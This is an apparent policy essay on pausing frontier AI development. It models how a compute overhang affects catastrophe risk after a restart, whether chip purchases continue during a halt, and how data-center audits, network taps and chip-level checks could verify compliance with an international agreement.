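Many supporters of a pause expect it to end badly unless someone plans how to end it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the plan's view that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says a simple slowdown is probably still better than nothing, but warns that a failed one could leave the world with more compute and less political will.

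### A model of pausing and restarting

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out when an overhang would raise or lower risk. His model follows a lab from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at a speed of

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the lab's compute, x is the share it spends on making models more capable, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability F. The main assumptions are:

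- Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.
- Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.
- For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start, because better models help with it.
- Without a pause, the climb takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project.
- Half of the danger comes from operating a model and grows with each month of use. The other half comes from each gain in capability, however fast the lab makes it.

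Suppose the lab pauses for d months, starting in month z. It would have reached some later capability level in month t without the pause. After the pause, the time it spends crossing that level is multiplied by

A / (A + C), where A = 2^(t/12) and C = 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

C is 1 for a 12-month pause at the very start. Compute has quadrupled by the time the lab resumes, so research runs twice as fast and the lab crosses the first levels in half the usual time. The advantage shrinks as capability rises, and the lab crosses the last levels in 74 percent of the usual time. It finishes only 5.2 months late. It crosses the upper half of the capability range, where Gan places three-quarters of the danger, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

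In Gan's model, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent despite this rush, even if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime. This is because the lab spends an extra year operating its first model, which is not very dangerous, and then less time operating the dangerous ones. A later pause helps less because the lab spends it operating a more dangerous model. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk.

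This result depends heavily on assuming that a gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. The table compares his assumption with one in which the monthly danger from advancing rises with the square of the speed. Both assumptions make an unpaused climb equally dangerous. The table also shows what happens if the lab gets no new chips during the pause.

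| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start (75% without one) | Danger proportional to speed | Danger rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps doubling every six months | 70% | 78% |
| Compute stays the same during the pause | 76% | 76% |

Whether an overhang lowers or raises risk therefore depends on which of the two assumptions is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured that. The assumption under which it raises risk seems more plausible for a sudden restart, because people would have less time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrived.

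Productive safety research matters more than either effect. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause that begins in month 1.5 and moves the freed compute to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent. If the lab instead uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns less than a quarter as fast, so the most profitable use of the chips would waste much of the pause. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the 20 percent is only an illustration.

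The lab also doesn't have to use its overhang. After a one-year pause, it could follow its original path by spending 12.5 percent of its compute on capability research instead of 50 percent, leaving the rest for customers and safety. A government could require this limit if it still controlled the restart, but nobody could enforce it if an agreement had collapsed.

### Would companies keep buying chips during a halt?

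Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and lists this as a limitation of the model. A halt might instead discourage companies from buying chips, which would shrink the overhang. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps, releasing products to see what they earn before investing more. If training stopped, they would have no better products to test.

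Redeployment weakens this reply, because income from inference can pay for more chips. The earlier estimates suggest that a training halt would slow construction without ending it. If rents fell by 30 percent, five-year contracts would bring in about $6.8 million to $13.1 million per megawatt a year. Building a site costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, so only the better-paying contracts would still cover the cost of new sites. In a general halt, rents would fall by 80 to 90 percent, and almost nobody would build.

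The next table shows what this could mean after three years. World AI capacity has been growing 2.6 times a year, and the middle row assumes that a training halt reduces this to 1.6 times. The last row assumes that chips last five years. One research speed column uses Gan's assumption that a hundredfold increase in compute makes research 10 times faster, and the other uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 25 times faster.

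| Three-year halt | Compute, relative to the start | Research speed at restart (Gan) | Research speed at restart (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt, chip orders unaffected | 18 times | 4.2 times | 7.4 times |
| Training halt, slower growth | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| General halt, no new chips | 0.85 times | 0.9 times | 0.9 times |

The halt that costs owners the least therefore builds up the most compute. A general halt leaves no overhang of chips, but the existing stock takes years to wear out. After such rapid growth, 85 percent of capacity is less than two years old, so it would still work three years later. Idle chips may last longer than busy ones. A single-firm halt creates no industry-wide overhang, because rivals use their new chips immediately.

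Even a lab that bought no chips during a halt might be able to buy more compute for the same money afterward. AI Impacts, a research group, has published the argument that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. Prices seem likely to keep falling if chip factories continue to serve other customers, but a general halt would remove much of the income that pays for better AI chips.

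Governments could limit the overhang directly by restricting new chips while letting companies use the ones they have. Rodriguez and Cox describe a version in Plan A, in which countries hold compute growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits. Forethought leans toward a stricter rule that would ban new compute and new chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. It argues mainly that governments could easily allow more chips later, whereas people would strongly resist destroying valuable data centers.

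Forethought admits that its approach has drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning humans cannot follow, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. It isn't certain which approach is safer.

A limit on chips would probably slow software too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) modeled this link using OpenAI's spending forecasts. In the model, slower compute growth delayed AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Progress since then has been faster than the forecast assumed, and the model leaves out the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software, so the four-year gap may be much too large.

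### When inference is AI research

Inference can advance AI, although all of these estimates treat it as a safe use of the freed chips. A lab can run thousands of copies of an existing model as research assistants that write code, design experiments and look for better algorithms. The workload on the chips looks much like that of serving a software company. Lifland's low estimate of the effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay assumes that such research continues.

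Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to separate from inference, because most of its compute goes to inference. During a halt, a lab could generate and score a model's attempts at tasks, store the best ones, and train on them as soon as the halt ended.

The AI Futures Project sees this problem even in its simplest proposal, which would require labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A lab could have a friendly customer generate the data and send it back, or train later on records of its customers' activity. The group suggests banning labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Its proposal would still let engineers make inference more efficient, which adds to the overhang because each chip then does more.

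Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, and the AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two. It proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less useful.

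Even a small amount of secret research could weaken a halt. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly used 5 percent of its compute for capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent, would still progress about a third as fast as before. After a year of compute growth, 5 percent of the larger total would support almost two-thirds of the original speed. On the AI Futures Project's estimate of the returns to compute, progress would start at about a fifth of the original speed, which is still far from a halt.

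### Keeping compute in permitted uses

Proposals to verify a halt differ in how much cheating they could catch and in how much of the hardware's value they would preserve.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | Redeployment value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and resident auditors | False claims about how a lab divides its compute, if auditors or staff notice | Usable now within one country | Very little |
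| Monitored data centers | Unapproved models and hidden training at declared sites | Designs and early tests; a few years with serious effort | About 0.1–1% of a new site's cost, plus some flexibility |
| Checks built into chips | Chips that move or run without permission | Partly available; trusted versions need new hardware | Little, unless buyers fear a remote shutdown |
| Consolidation under a treaty | Large undeclared clusters, and misuse at monitored sites | A proposal | Much of the value of buildings that have to close |
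| Retirement of chips | Missing chips, if inspectors have a complete count | Physically simple, politically very hard | All of it |

Governments could start with reports because they require almost no new technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reports on how data centers use their chips, with an international agency to check each country's system. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might suffice within one country if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors who have the same access as privileged employees. Neither method would work well against a government that helped its own companies cheat.

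For that case, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centers. It would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between servers. They send the inspectors only a hash, a short code that commits the owner to the data without revealing it.
2. The owner stores the data.
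3. The inspectors later choose random samples.
4. The owner feeds each sample into a sealed computer room, where machines repeat the calculation and report only an agreed fact, such as whether it came from an approved model.

Even rare random checks can catch a large violation. If inspectors tested one calculation in a million and a secret training run needed ten million calculations, the run would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping every check. Cankaya thinks the system has to identify individual calculations, because inspectors can't learn enough about what a lab is doing from the overall ratio of training to inference.

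The cost could be small. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the equipment would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent as much as a new data center, or $40 million to $400 million for the one-gigawatt site described earlier, though nobody has yet deployed it on this scale. The same source estimates that 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare.

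*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic questions that engineers still have to answer, including whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it. Governments could not yet order a fully verifiable data center in 2026, when IFP, an American think tank, recommended that government and industry work together on one.

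A simpler retrofit would limit how fast servers can exchange data, which would make training impractical but leave inference mostly unaffected. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of adjustments for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. Developers could get around part of this limit with training methods that communicate less often, and the limit might make the largest models harder to serve.

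Such a retrofit is meant to increase asset specificity. The owner would lose the use of an expensive training network and could not quickly return the chips to training. But inference needs little of that network, so the chips could still earn most of their potential revenue from customers. For a training halt, this looks like the best tradeoff among the proposals, provided inspectors can stop the owner from reinstalling the network. It would do less to limit AI agents that carry out research through inference.

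Checks inside the chips could cover hardware that leaves a declared site. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher suggests chips that can report their location, along with physical inspections and matched reductions in compute. Under Plan A, chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, and each country may distrust chips that the other could have tampered with. Cankaya avoids the problem by relying on separate devices, partly because new AI hardware takes years to produce.

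### The price of a lasting halt

Even good monitoring may not sustain an agreement while compute keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused, one of them six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years of chip growth, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to detect the violation and respond. Each country would have to pay for closer monitoring, which would eventually cost more than the agreement was worth to it.

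In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. But the reasoning is a strong case for governments to limit new chips as well as monitor existing ones, even though such limits would reduce what suppliers earn during the halt.

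Treaties could go further by specifying where chips are located. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips, while preserving current AI applications. Plan A would put new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's data centers if it detected cheating. Existing data centers cannot be moved, so if a treaty closed a one-gigawatt site and moved its chips, the owner could lose much of the $17.5 billion it had spent on the building and power supply.

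Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy data centers. A cheater might copy its models elsewhere before the attack, and a country that retaliated would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Redeployment makes the threat less believable, because the more each country's data centers earn from permitted work, the more it has to lose by retaliating.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes dismantling both the chips and the factories that make them, which is the most lasting solution. This removes the overhang instead of guarding it, but it requires a reliable count of the chips and would end most of their permitted uses. A government that wanted to compensate owners would pay far less after a general halt than after a training halt. On the earlier estimates, the nearly new chips and servers at a one-gigawatt site, which cost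 $22.4 billion, would still be worth about $15 billion in a training halt but at most $2.5 billion in a general halt.
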